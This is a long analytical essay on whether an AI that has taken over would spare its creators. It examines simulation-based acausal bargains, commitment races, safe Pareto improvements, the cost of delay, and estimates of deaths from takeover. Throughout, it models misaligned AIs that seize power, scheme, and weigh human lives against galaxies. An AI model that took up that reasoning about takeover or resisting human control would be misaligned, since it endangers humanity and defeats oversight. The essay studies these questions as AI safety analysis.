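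Critch's definition of stealing also matters, because it covers only victims capable of mutual coordination and excludes predation and parasitism where these are stable and expected. An AI's permanent rule over a helpless species could fit that exception. One commenter objects that the question combines stealing from one's own group with stealing from outsiders, and that "stealing from outsiders is good" might be the natural answer if the two were asked about separately. Critch's essay anticipates part of this objection, saying that civilisations which steal only from outsiders already accept a norm against stealing among themselves and could recognise that it extends further. This may be true, but the AI has no need to treat its creators as members of its group.

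### Why niceness and not corkscrews?

Soares has a more basic objection, which is that there is no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to its creators. He accepts that some copies of us are in simulations, though he thinks they are probably few compared with those in ordinary physics. But the simulators might instead reward an AI for being very good at achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews as well as paperclips. He gives the corkscrews as an illustration, not as something the AI should take seriously. He thinks people imagine simulators who want kindness because they themselves want things to turn out well, and that someone without this wish would have no reason to single out that possibility.

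The objection applies to every kind of stronger entity. For any being that rewards restraint, one can imagine another that offers an equal reward for the opposite. If the AI considers the two equally likely, their offers cancel, and the only remaining effect of restraint is that the AI gives up the planet. Philosophers have long made a similar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. They point out that other gods might reward disbelief.

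A simple model shows when the offers cancel. Suppose that sparing its creators loses the AI one planet if its world is real. With probability *a*, it is in a simulation whose operators pay *k* planets for restraint, and with probability *b*, the operators pay *k* planets for taking everything. Restraint is then worthwhile for an AI with linear values if

*k*(*a* − *b*) > 1 − *a* − *b*.

| Chance of a reward for restraint, *a* | Chance of a reward for taking everything, *b* | Reward in planets, *k* | Expected net gain from restraint, in planets |
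|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10 | −0.98 |
| 1% | 1% | 10,000 | −0.98 |
| 1.1% | 1% | 10 | −0.97 |
| 1.1% | 1% | 10,000 | +9.02 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 10,000 | −10.98 |

If sparing its creators and destroying them are equally likely to earn the AI the reward, the size of the reward makes no difference. If sparing them is even a tenth of a percentage point more likely to earn it, the AI should do so when the reward is large enough compared with the planet it gives up. It therefore matters that restraint takes so few of the AI's resources. But if destroying them is slightly more likely to earn the reward, a large reward gives the AI an extra reason to destroy them.

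Soares's examples do not fully cancel a reward for restraint, because an AI can make corkscrews in other galaxies and still spare Earth. If simulators reward it in proportion to how much of the universe it uses for its own purposes, sparing one planet hardly lowers the reward, unless doing so delays the AI's expansion. Only simulators who want the creators dead, or who give nothing to an AI that leaves any resources unused, directly offset those who want the creators alive.

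But rival demands, such as Soares's gold obelisks, also compete for the simulators' resources. Suppose the AI expects the simulators to offer a thousand planets in total, divided equally among a million possible demands. Meeting any one demand then earns it a thousandth of a planet on average, which is too little to justify giving up a whole one. The AI would break even only if restraint received a thousand times its equal share. A slight lean toward restraint may be enough to outweigh the opposite demand, but restraint must also be one of the more common things that stronger entities want.

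### Who would want creators spared?

The best reason to expect stronger entities to want restraint is that evolved species, or AIs loyal to them, may run many of the simulations, as in Matolcsi's scheme. Such simulators may well sympathise with defeated creators, and it is harder to think of a common motive for wanting them dead. An AI that killed its own makers gains nothing when a stranger does the same. This answers Soares on his own terms, because it bases its claims about what simulators would want on how they are likely to arise. But it depends on how much of the universe evolved species and their loyal AIs control. If most of the resources belong to AIs that overthrew their makers, the typical simulator may have no interest in creators and may prefer the simulated AI to work towards the simulator's own goals.

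Entities that might be defeated have a selfish reason to support protection for the weak, but the weakest of them have the least to offer. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom observes that powerful or prestigious individuals and coalitions have more say when a group forms its norms. If ninety-nine civilisations each control one galaxy and set aside a hundredth of it to reward restraint, together they offer 0.99 galaxies. A single civilisation with 10,000 galaxies could outbid them by offering one galaxy, a ten-thousandth of what it owns.

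Simple, limited norms may also be easier to agree on than detailed ones. *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists principles that advanced civilisations might share. Two of them favour the creators: give some weight to every being whose welfare matters morally, and avoid irreversible destruction. An AI might satisfy the second just by storing scans of its creators' brains. The post also proposes the list only for reflective, cooperative agents who care about what happens across the universe. They are the most likely to be kind anyway, so we can infer little from the list about how other entities would behave.

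Many powerful civilisations might have no opinion on the matter. The post gives examples from fiction and speculative science. In the 1960s, the writer Stanisław Lem suggested that advanced civilisations may stop expanding and merge into their environment. Some might hide because they expect contact to lead to war. The futurist John Smart thinks they turn inward, to ever denser and more efficient forms of computation, and don't contact younger civilisations, to avoid making them all alike. The astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that intelligence may fade once a civilisation has adapted so fully to its environment that nothing surprises it. In another proposal, civilisations sleep for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for efficient computation, and meanwhile do little except stop others from taking their resources.

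Such civilisations would not reward an AI for restraint or for ruthlessness, so they lower both *a* and *b* in the model. This can turn the AI's average gain from restraint into a loss. In the fourth row of the table, the AI gains about nine planets on average by sparing its creators. If only one in a hundred of those simulators cared enough to reward any AI, both chances would be a hundred times smaller, and the AI would lose about 0.9 of a planet on average.

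It is also hard to tell from Earth whether stronger entities would lean towards restraint or away from it. Critch gives an example in which 20 per cent of civilisations call some act bad and 10 per cent call it good, both for simple reasons, while the other 70 per cent call it good for a reason that is very hard to understand. People who could follow only the simple reasons might wrongly guess that "bad" was the more common answer. Every argument above for or against a lean towards restraint is simple, and a superintelligence may know others.

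## When would the AI or humanity have to commit, and can commitments backfire?

Some of the AI's reasons for restraint depend on what it doesn't yet know, such as whether anything stronger exists or whether its world is a simulation, and it can lose these reasons by finding out. Suppose two AIs are going to meet, each thinks it is equally likely to be the stronger, and the winner will hold 100 galaxies. They consider a rule that the winner leaves the loser one galaxy. If each AI's utility is the square root of the number of galaxies it holds, its expected utility is about 5.5 with the rule (half of √99 plus half of √1) and 5 without it (half of √100), so both AIs favour the rule. But once one of them learns that it is the stronger, keeping the rule lowers its utility from 10 to 9.95, so it would rather take everything.

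If such a rule also covers an AI's creators, they need the AI to follow it even after learning that it has won. The AI might do so because its decision theory requires it to follow policies it would have chosen without that knowledge, or because it committed itself to the rule beforehand.

### Paying after the coin has landed

The standard test of the first possibility is the coin toss described earlier, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A predictor rewards you on heads only if you would have paid on tails.

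| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss | Value once you know it is tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +10,000 | −100 | +4,950 | −100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nesov rules out the easy solution of signing a contract in advance. You first hear of the game after the coin has come up tails, and the predictor will never make the offer again. He even supposes that the coin lands tails in almost every quantum branch, so practically no other version of you collects the $10,000.

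According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay, while an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays. The EDT agent considers everything it knows, including that the coin came up tails, so it compares the figures in the last column. The UDT agent compares the averages before the toss.

The case for paying is stronger in a symmetric version. The predictor asks for 100 dollars whichever way the coin lands, then gives you 10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that would pay either way ends up with 9,900 dollars, and one that would refuse either way gets nothing. An AI in the middle of Oesterheld's donation ladder is in roughly this position, since it can give to those below and receive from those above. The strongest AI can only give, which puts it in the position of the agent asked to pay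 in Nesov's original version.

People disagree about whether an agent should reason like this. One commenter on Matolcsi's post rejects updatelessness because only the real world matters to them. Another replies that anyone who thinks this should be puzzled if they ever want to bind their later self, who will know more about which world is real. The first commenter answers that the later self has different incentives. Suppose a driver will rescue you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him in town. You want him to expect payment, but once you are in town, you would be better off keeping the money. Soares says he would pay even if he had promised nothing, because when he imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert.

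An AI would also have to ignore facts that are less clear-cut than a coin toss, such as how rarely civilisations like its creators' keep control of their AIs. Soares admits that nobody has a good account of how to be updateless about such facts. He suggests that the agent may learn the fact as long as it doesn't base the decision on it, and that it should agree to ignore the fact in this way only if it gains more than using the fact would be worth to it. Restraint seems able to meet this standard, since the AI would ignore the fact only when deciding about its creators, and would give up at most what their planet is worth to it. It is harder to say what it would mean for a decision not to depend on a fact that affects so much of the AI's other reasoning.

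### Binding oneself before looking

Matolcsi's scheme doesn't require the AI to be updateless, because the AI has to commit before it starts testing whether its world is a simulation. According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, building successors clever enough to see through the deception or starting to colonise space on a large scale would already count as testing.

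A calculation shows why the AI might accept this condition. Suppose it has linear values and thinks there is an even chance that its world is a simulation whose operators would give it ten planets for restraint. If the world is real, restraint loses it one planet. Committing at once therefore has an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 planets. If the AI could first find out which world it is in without being noticed, it would commit only in the simulation and expect to gain 5, just half a planet more. If the operators withhold the reward from an AI they catch looking, then looking has the lower expected gain once the chance of being caught exceeds 10 per cent. Operators who can read the AI's thoughts would almost certainly catch it.

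The AI may find it difficult to bind itself. Matolcsi notes that to change its goals reliably and permanently, it would basically have to solve the alignment problem for itself. He would give it as much time as it needs, and thinks it would be wise to solve this problem anyway before building smarter successors. But the AI must do this before it becomes much more intelligent, with about the ability that was enough to take over one planet, and a badly written restriction might not survive a billion years of self-improvement.

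### Can anyone promise on behalf of a later civilisation?

The human survivors would face a version of the same problem. Before anyone knows whether humanity will keep control of its AI, a promise to give up ten planets if it does, in exchange for one if it doesn't, may look attractive. But the survivors would have to keep that promise after learning that they are safe.

Matolcsi wants to commit himself now for this reason. He fears that after a million comfortable years he will be a total utilitarian who no longer thinks saving one planet is worth giving up ten. He describes his pledge as his present self yelling at his future self to rescue people, even though his future self no longer has anything at stake.

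Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in the comments that people should commit only to considering the argument carefully later, and to carrying out the scheme if it still seems good. He thinks acausal trade could be very dangerous, so people should avoid commitments stronger than necessary. Matolcsi agrees that he shouldn't make a blanket commitment while nobody knows how to handle blackmail. But he worries that his future self, with nothing at stake, will think carefully and talk himself out of going through with the scheme. He therefore proposes pledging to carry it out if no serious new problems appear and the benefits and drawbacks still look roughly as they did in 2024.

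Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, doubts that this is a commitment, because he sees no way for anyone today to bind people after superintelligence arrives. He compares it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever becomes rich, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi accepts that he can't literally bind anyone, but thinks the adult would usually keep a solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. He says he is asking for no more than that.

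Wei Dai isn't persuaded. A rich adult hardly notices such a small sum because each extra dollar matters less to him. Future utilitarians who spend resources directly on what they ultimately value may not have these diminishing returns, so giving up the same fraction would matter much more to them. He grants that they might do it out of moral uncertainty, in case they owe something to their former selves. Someone asks why he expects his future self to keep to UDT, which can also require an agent to give something up after the fact. He answers that he no longer fully endorses UDT, and that if his future self follows something like it, it will be because it seems right at the time, not because of any earlier commitment.

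I think Wei Dai has the stronger argument about what a promise can do, but payment may not depend on promises. Soares, who is otherwise sceptical of the scheme, expects some competent civilisations to look for the points where their own history could have gone wrong and pay whoever can save those branches. They would pay because they prefer a multiverse in which everyone lives and the survivors are slightly poorer. If he is right, the pledge matters mainly as evidence of what people like Matolcsi care about.

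The AI has to allow for all this when it estimates its chance of being paid. One commenter says that a young AI won't know whether the survivors will keep their word, so it will put the chance at 0.5 and still accept. Ignorance doesn't justify that particular number, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Let *c* be the probability that a civilisation which keeps control actually carries out the scheme. The condition from the earlier section, with *w* the fraction of civilisations that keep control and *nk* the planets each of them pays out, becomes

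*cwnk* > 1 − *w*.

If half of all civilisations keep control, each one that honours the deal must set aside slightly more than two planets when *c* is 0.5, and slightly more than a hundred when *c* is 0.01. An AI that maximises expected planets values a 1 per cent chance that every surviving civilisation honours the deal as much as a certainty that 1 per cent of them do. Doubts about human promises therefore increase the number of planets civilisations must offer, but the deal can still work unless careful reflection reliably leads them to stop caring about strangers' lost planets. In that case *c* could be close to zero everywhere.

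### Offers, threats and hostages

Shlegeris's worry about strong commitments is easiest to understand with threats. A threat is a plan to harm the other party unless it complies, even though carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. An offer, by contrast, makes the other party better off than if nobody had approached it.

Soares considers a plan in which surviving humans would run vast numbers of copies of an AI that cares only about its own reward signal, and would set the signal to zero for any copy that betrayed them. He classes this as a threat and expects an LDT agent to ignore it, because agents that give in to threats receive more of them. Suppose a blackmailer gains 9 units if the victim yields, and loses 1 unit by carrying out the threat if the victim refuses. If the victim yields with probability *y*, threatening is worthwhile when 9*y* > 1 − *y*, or *y* > 0.1,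 so a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening an agent that is known never to yield.

According to Soares, humans are stubborn enough to carry out a threat that doesn't work only if they would see clearly that the AI was going to refuse and spend the resources anyway. People who make a threat because it might work don't meet this standard. He also thinks an AI that yielded to the sincerely stubborn would encourage others to damage their own minds until they were equally stubborn, and then to hide the traces.

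This argument explains why an AI would want to be the kind of agent that refuses, but it doesn't show that nobody will threaten it. DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that an agent can't count on the other side to choose its policy in response to the agent's own. A blackmailer may have committed to its threat on a guess that the victim would yield, and if the victim refuses, both suffer.

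Matolcsi's defence that his offer isn't a threat works best for the basic version of the scheme, in which an uncooperative paperclip maximiser loses nothing it would otherwise have had. The defence is weaker for the version aimed at AIs that care about survival, where the operators would switch off an uncooperative AI with a probability of at least 75 per cent. A 25 per cent chance of survival may be a gain compared with never existing, but it looks like a punishment compared with being left to run. An AI that refuses threats would need to decide which comparison is right, and its decision theory doesn't obviously settle this.

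Offers can also attract blackmail, because a civilisation that offers resources in exchange for the safety of strangers gives others a motive to endanger them. An AI with no use for Earth's matter might keep humans in danger, or create new ones to endanger, because a distant civilisation would give it resources to stop. That civilisation could reduce the risk by compensating an AI only for sparing resources it would otherwise have used, but identifying those resources would require knowing a good deal about the AI's goals.

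### Why agents might race to commit

An AI that has good reason to commit early to restraint may have equally good reason to commit early to demands. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, since they threaten whoever seems likely to give in and give in to any credible threat. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. When two of these agents play, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.

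An agent commits "first" here if it makes its commitment before thinking about the other's, even if it does so later in time, so the problem can arise between agents who never meet. A distant agent that models the AI's reasoning can respond to what the AI has decided, so the AI has an incentive to decide before it has reasoned very far about the distant agent. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once.

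DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, with a delay before either can check what the other has done. To see why both might do it, suppose each can demand 60 or 40 per cent. If both demand 60, they fight, and each gets 10. If both demand 40, they split the remainder and get 50 each.

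| Share that the first AI gets | Second AI demands 60 | Second AI demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| First AI demands 60 | 10 | 60 |
| First AI demands 40 | 40 | 50 |

If the first AI knew that the other had locked in 60, it would ask for 40. But suppose it thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance of this. Demanding 60 then yields 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 on average, while demanding 40 yields 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48, so it locks in 60. If the second AI has the same beliefs, it does the same. They fight and each gets 10, even though both calculated correctly. Demanding 60 is the better choice whenever an AI thinks the chance that the other has locked in 60 is below 25 per cent.

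DiGiovanni uses this distinction between what is best in advance and what turns out best to criticise confident claims that rational agents will avoid conflict. Every war leaves both sides worse off than some settlement would have, but that doesn't mean risking war was a mistake. He expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but thinks the usual arguments for this are too weak.

One of those arguments is that AIs will all make fair demands and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This works if nearly everyone does it, but agents under pressure to commit before they communicate may not arrive at the same policy. They may also disagree about what is fair. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One thinks that bullying means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of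 the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet and are locked into all-out war over the difference.

Yudkowsky has suggested that agents who disagree about fairness should make a series of offers, each slightly worse for both sides, until they find one that both accept. Neither would then gain by having a more selfish idea of fairness. DiGiovanni replies with the example of a misaligned AI called Clippy, which is confident that its opponent, Friendly, will back down without a fight. Clippy refuses to join the procedure because it reasons that if it did, Friendly would have less to fear from a clash and so would demand more. DiGiovanni argues that updatelessness doesn't solve the problem either. It can keep an agent from making a foolish commitment that ignores useful information,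 but two updateless agents will still ignore each other's demands, because taking them into account would weaken their bargaining positions.

Kokotajlo hopes that any AI foolish enough to rush into such commitments would also be too foolish to take over a planet, but he wouldn't count on it, because agents face pressure to commit before they have had time to become wise. He also takes little comfort from how rarely people make devastating threats, since people can't alter their own code to make a threat credible. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything.

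If the AI promises to leave its creators one planet, that promise is unlikely to conflict with another agent's commitment, because it requires nothing from anyone else. But commitments made while bargaining over how much the creators get can prevent a trade. If the AI has committed to offering only one planet, and a distant agent that cares about the creators has committed to demanding a galaxy, there is no trade, even though both would have preferred some deal in between.

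### Safer ways to disagree

The main technical remedy is the safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true however the parties would otherwise have bargained. The parties can then accept it without agreeing on what is fair or on who would have backed down.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The two players agree in advance to replace the real game with a symbolic one, in which each writes down "dare" or "swerve". They also commit to act on the result, and to pay each other where necessary, so that they receive the amounts in the last column.

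| Choices (player 1, player 2) | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling leaves the strategic situation unchanged, so the players have no reason to dare more or less often. But in every row, neither player is worse off and at least one is better off. Even a player who was certain of winning the original game therefore has no reason to refuse the new payoffs, though that player would refuse to toss a coin for the prize.

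The example assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way, and that they can make binding joint commitments and transfer value. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify afterwards. In the 2026 paper, they test several methods on randomly generated games and find that allowing payments between players makes safe improvements substantially more common and larger. A safe improvement only has to benefit the parties to the agreement, so it guarantees nothing to defeated creators, though they would benefit indirectly if it prevented a war that would have destroyed their planet.

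*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) analyses another method, renegotiation. Each agent keeps its original demand, but if the demands clash, the agents propose less destructive outcomes and accept one they all proposed. Under suitable conditions, no agent does worse than if it had fully given in to the others. In the contested-resource example, two AIs that both demanded 60 per cent would then end up with at least 40 each instead of 10.

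But if a clash leaves an AI with 40, demanding 60 is never worse for it than demanding 40, so it has no reason to moderate its demands. Insurance can similarly make people careless. DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to accept such an arrangement only if taking part doesn't lead the other side to demand more. How they could verify this is an open question.

The oldest idea of this kind is the surrogate goal. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. It could make hostage-taking less dangerous. A civilisation that cares about defeated creators elsewhere might make itself care just as much about something harmless, such as whether anyone deletes a certain file. If deleting the file takes less effort than harming people, a blackmailer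 would threaten to delete it instead, and carrying out that threat would hurt nobody. The civilisation must give in to the new threat exactly as readily as to the old one, or the blackmailer will go back to threatening people.

DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe improvements without prompting, but that they or their developers might accidentally rule these improvements out first. A surrogate goal, for example, arguably works only if an agent adopts it before making its other bargaining commitments. Developers might also sensibly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

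## How much could such reasoning secure, and for whom?

Even if one of these arguments persuades the AI and it makes whatever commitment the bargain requires, its creators could receive anything from a computer that runs copies of their minds to half of everything the AI would otherwise have owned. Bushnaq's limit, which caps their share at roughly their chance of having won, leaves most of this range open, so the outcome depends mainly on how much the AI would lose by granting each share.

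In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how much matter a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect. Because space is expanding, even light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Within that distance are about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. One star system is therefore between 10⁻²³ and 10⁻²¹ of the total, at least ten times Soares's figure of 10⁻²⁴. The difference hardly affects his argument, and the odds of the 75 coin tosses he used as a comparison fall within Ord's range.

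The shares below assume 10²² stars, the middle of that range, and count only the matter the creators would keep.

| What the creators get | Share of the reachable universe | Who thinks it attainable |
|---|---|---|
| A one-kilogram computer running stored minds | 10⁻⁵² | Greenblatt; Soares, but only if his other arguments are wrong or aliens pay |
| Earth | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ | Matolcsi, Greenblatt |
| A star system | 10⁻²² | Greenblatt; Finnveden, if distant agents value such civilisations |
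| A galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Bostrom, if the creators gave the AI a porous value |
| Half of everything | 0.5 | Noosphere89; Matolcsi hopes for even more from an AI that wants only to survive |

Apart from Noosphere89, whose argument from infinite numbers fails, none of these writers expects an ordinary paperclip maximiser to give up a galaxy.

### The cost of delay

The table leaves out what is probably the AI's largest loss, the galaxies that move out of reach while its expansion is delayed. Matolcsi points out that the fastest way to expand may be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. An AI that spares its creators has to build more slowly or somewhere else.

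Matolcsi cites Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Both figures are in Ord's paper, and a simple calculation gives similar ones. The reachable sphere has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. That is between three and four of the sphere's 20 billion galaxies.

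Compared with this, the planet is negligible. Ord calculates that each second of delay loses thousands of stars, so an AI would lose thousands of times more by pausing for one second than by giving its creators the whole solar system forever.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses how long keeping people alive would delay the AI. The AI could build at full speed until it could make shelters, then move people into them before its industry boiled the oceans. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month. Leaving Earth habitable and building in space instead would probably delay it by less than a year, and almost certainly by less than three years. He also suggests that keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their minds) might use about a trillionth of the AI's resources, equivalent to a delay of two days.

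| What the AI does | Delay | Share lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans people and keeps only the uploads | 2 days | 10⁻¹² | 0.02 |
| Moves people into shelters | 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.3 |
| Leaves Earth habitable | 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.6 |
| Leaves Earth habitable | 3 years | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 11 |

Once the AI has accepted the delay, giving humans a larger share of resources takes little more from it. Greenblatt thinks that giving them an entire star after a few decades would be a negligible loss compared with the delay, unless the AI particularly values resources close to Earth. Surviving the first few years on a habitable planet is therefore the hardest thing for the creators to secure.

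The AI loses a larger share to delay if rival civilisations are also expanding, because they claim whatever it doesn't reach first. Matolcsi argues that the nearest are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since otherwise one would already have conquered Earth. He concludes that the AI loses at most one part in a hundred million by waiting a year.

The grabby aliens model gives a similar figure. At Ord's average density, its smallest territory, a hundred thousand galaxies, would fill a sphere with a radius of about 280 million light-years. Shrinking that radius by one light-year removes about one part in 94 million. For the largest territory, 30 million galaxies, the loss is about one part in 600 million. These are larger shares, but of a much smaller total. The AI with the smallest territory would lose only about a thousandth of a galaxy per year of delay, so if it cares about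 the number of paperclips, it should accept less compensation. The civilisations that might compensate it would also own less.

Sparing Earth may not delay the AI if it has other reasons to wait. Ord argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster, or success more likely, by even one part in 5 billion. Matolcsi thinks a sensible AI would first make sure it could control its probes, and it could build its industry on Mars in the meantime.

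But some AIs would be less patient. If an AI valued everything 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.08 per cent of the value by waiting a month, roughly fifty million times what it would lose from receding galaxies. Greenblatt adds that several AIs racing to expand might be unable to agree to slow down, and one that stopped to protect people could lose a large part of its share to the others. He also thinks impatient AIs are less likely to take over and more likely to accept a deal with humans.

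### Linear values and bounded goals

*The precipice* (Ord 2020) says that the relative loss from delay is what matters for humanity's potential. But an AI with linear values would care about the absolute loss, because three galaxies are worth the same to it whether it owns ten galaxies or 20 billion.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that an AI that cares slightly about humans might still choose the galaxies it would lose by preserving Earth, every time. Similarly, someone who values peaches at 5 dollars and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, the willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources however much that is. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. This is a fair description of people,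 but the commenter doubts that AIs produced by reinforcement learning would care in the same way.

An AI with linear values and no such kindness will spare its creators only at a profit, so the payment has to cover the delay. Let *d* be the share of its territory that the AI loses by sparing them, and *w*, as before, the fraction of civilisations that keep control. If all territories are the same size and every winner pays, each winner must set aside more than

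*d*(1 − *w*)/*w*

of its territory. Matolcsi expects that enough people alive today care about their friends and families to raise one part in ten million quite easily. If the AI loses one part in 5 billion, this is enough as long as more than about one civilisation in 500 keeps control. If it loses one part in a hundred million, more than one in eleven must. The ten planets in his original offer would not come close to paying for three galaxies, but he calls that number made up and would raise it for an AI that minded the delay.

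The creators could get far more from an AI that mainly wants to survive, protect its reward signal or finish a large but limited task. Under Matolcsi's terms, described earlier, such an AI would be certain to survive or succeed if it handed power to an aligned successor, but would have a 50 per cent chance if it merely spared Earth.

Suppose the AI puts the probability that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations at 1 per cent. Handing over power instead of only sparing Earth then adds half a percentage point to its overall chance of survival. It should hand over power if doing so in the real world would reduce its chance of survival there by less than about half a percentage point. Its decision therefore depends on how far it can trust the successor, not on how many galaxies it gives up.

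Such an offer could reward AIs for seizing power in order to trade it back. Matolcsi therefore adds that the operators of a simulation should also reward a highly capable AI in it that deliberately chooses not to scheme and lets humans train it to be aligned. They would save a copy of the AI from before the training changed its values, later revive that copy, and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed back power.

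Even an AI whose goal can be fully achieved may not be content with little. Soares expects an AI that cares only about its reward signal to use the whole universe to keep the signal at its maximum for as long as possible. It might always find some use for another galaxy. The bargain depends on how much one more galaxy would improve its prospects, compared with even a small chance of pleasing its simulators.

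### How many people would live to benefit?

The creators may also die before any bargain protects them. An AI that is still fighting for control may use weapons of mass destruction, and the rewards for restraint do little to discourage this. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward with each person killed, but he admits that this would matter little to an AI compared with a better chance of taking over first. To an AI with linear values, even an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of winning the reachable universe is worth more than a hundred trillion times as much as ten planets, unless the AI is almost certain that it is in a simulation.

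Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now alive would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He divides the risk of extinction among three causes:

- Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points.
- The takeover itself, including attempts to secure power afterwards, accounts for about 5.
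- AIs that actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them, account for about 4.

In the cases without extinction, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The total is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 per cent.

Greenblatt's view that a takeover might kill relatively few people rests partly on human coups, which are often surprisingly bloodless. Commenters object that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, whereas an AI with enough robots doesn't need one. Greenblatt replies that an AI could build up power gradually, and that mass killing might provoke a stronger response. He agrees that a weaker AI, or several competing ones, would be more dangerous. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 than 99 per cent. But one person replying to Greenblatt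 expects a takeover to kill about 89 per cent of people on average, partly because a misaligned AI might not weigh the pros and cons of killing them so calmly.

When asked how much of his hope that an AI would spare people rests on trade and how much on kindness, Greenblatt suggests "maybe 60% trade, 40% intrinsic", and says he is unsure. By trade he means every kind of outside incentive, including those from simulators and aliens the AI might actually meet. He later estimates a chance of about 35 per cent that AIs will care enough to give up more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive. He gives a chance of about 75 per cent that trade would make this worthwhile, provided that the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

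If each of those two conditions had an even chance of being met, independently of the other, the 75 per cent would fall to about 19. The same commenter who asked about the split thinks trade is much less likely to save people, because different buyers could want different things done with humans. A reader of the version published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives only 1 per cent to trade with humans who kept control in other branches and 5 to 10 per cent to all trade with aliens. This reader argues that trade with aliens would work only if they minded the loss of humanity so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere would not make up for it.

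### Alive, stored or sold

Greenblatt's estimates also depend on what counts as death. He includes making people very different without their consent, and uploading them against their will, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. He doesn't count other uploads as deaths, though many people would. One commenter thinks some religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens for a zoo.

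Even people who kept their bodies might live in shelters on a ruined planet, under an AI that decided everything important. Matolcsi would compensate the AI in full only if it left them free, but if others trading with it offered the same amount either way, the AI would have no reason to allow such freedom. People who care most about preventing suffering might consider a long, joyless captivity worse than a quick death.

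An AI that expects to trade may prefer to keep people as stored minds. Soares suggests that it might sell brain scans to friendly aliens, who might then run the minds and give them a small part of their territory, as he thinks we might do for another species in the same position. He prefers this hope to acausal trade because the aliens would meet the AI, learn what it wanted and trade with it directly. But they would still have to care more about human minds than about anything else they could buy.

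A commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that scans would also be easier to sell than a living civilisation. Some buyers may want humans out of curiosity, or prefer a perfect copy from the time of the takeover to a society that has spent millions of years in captivity. The AI could sell scans to all of them, and could rebuild the solar system later for a buyer who wanted one. Only buyers who insisted on the original, uninterrupted Earth would be disappointed. Greenblatt answers that keeping people physically alive doesn't take many more resources, and that buyers would probably want to respect humans' own preferences. By his figures, accepting a year's delay to leave Earth habitable would lose the AI about 180 times as many resources as scanning everyone. Both losses are tiny shares of the resources it could gain, but the AI would choose scans unless buyers offered more than the difference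 to keep Earth habitable.

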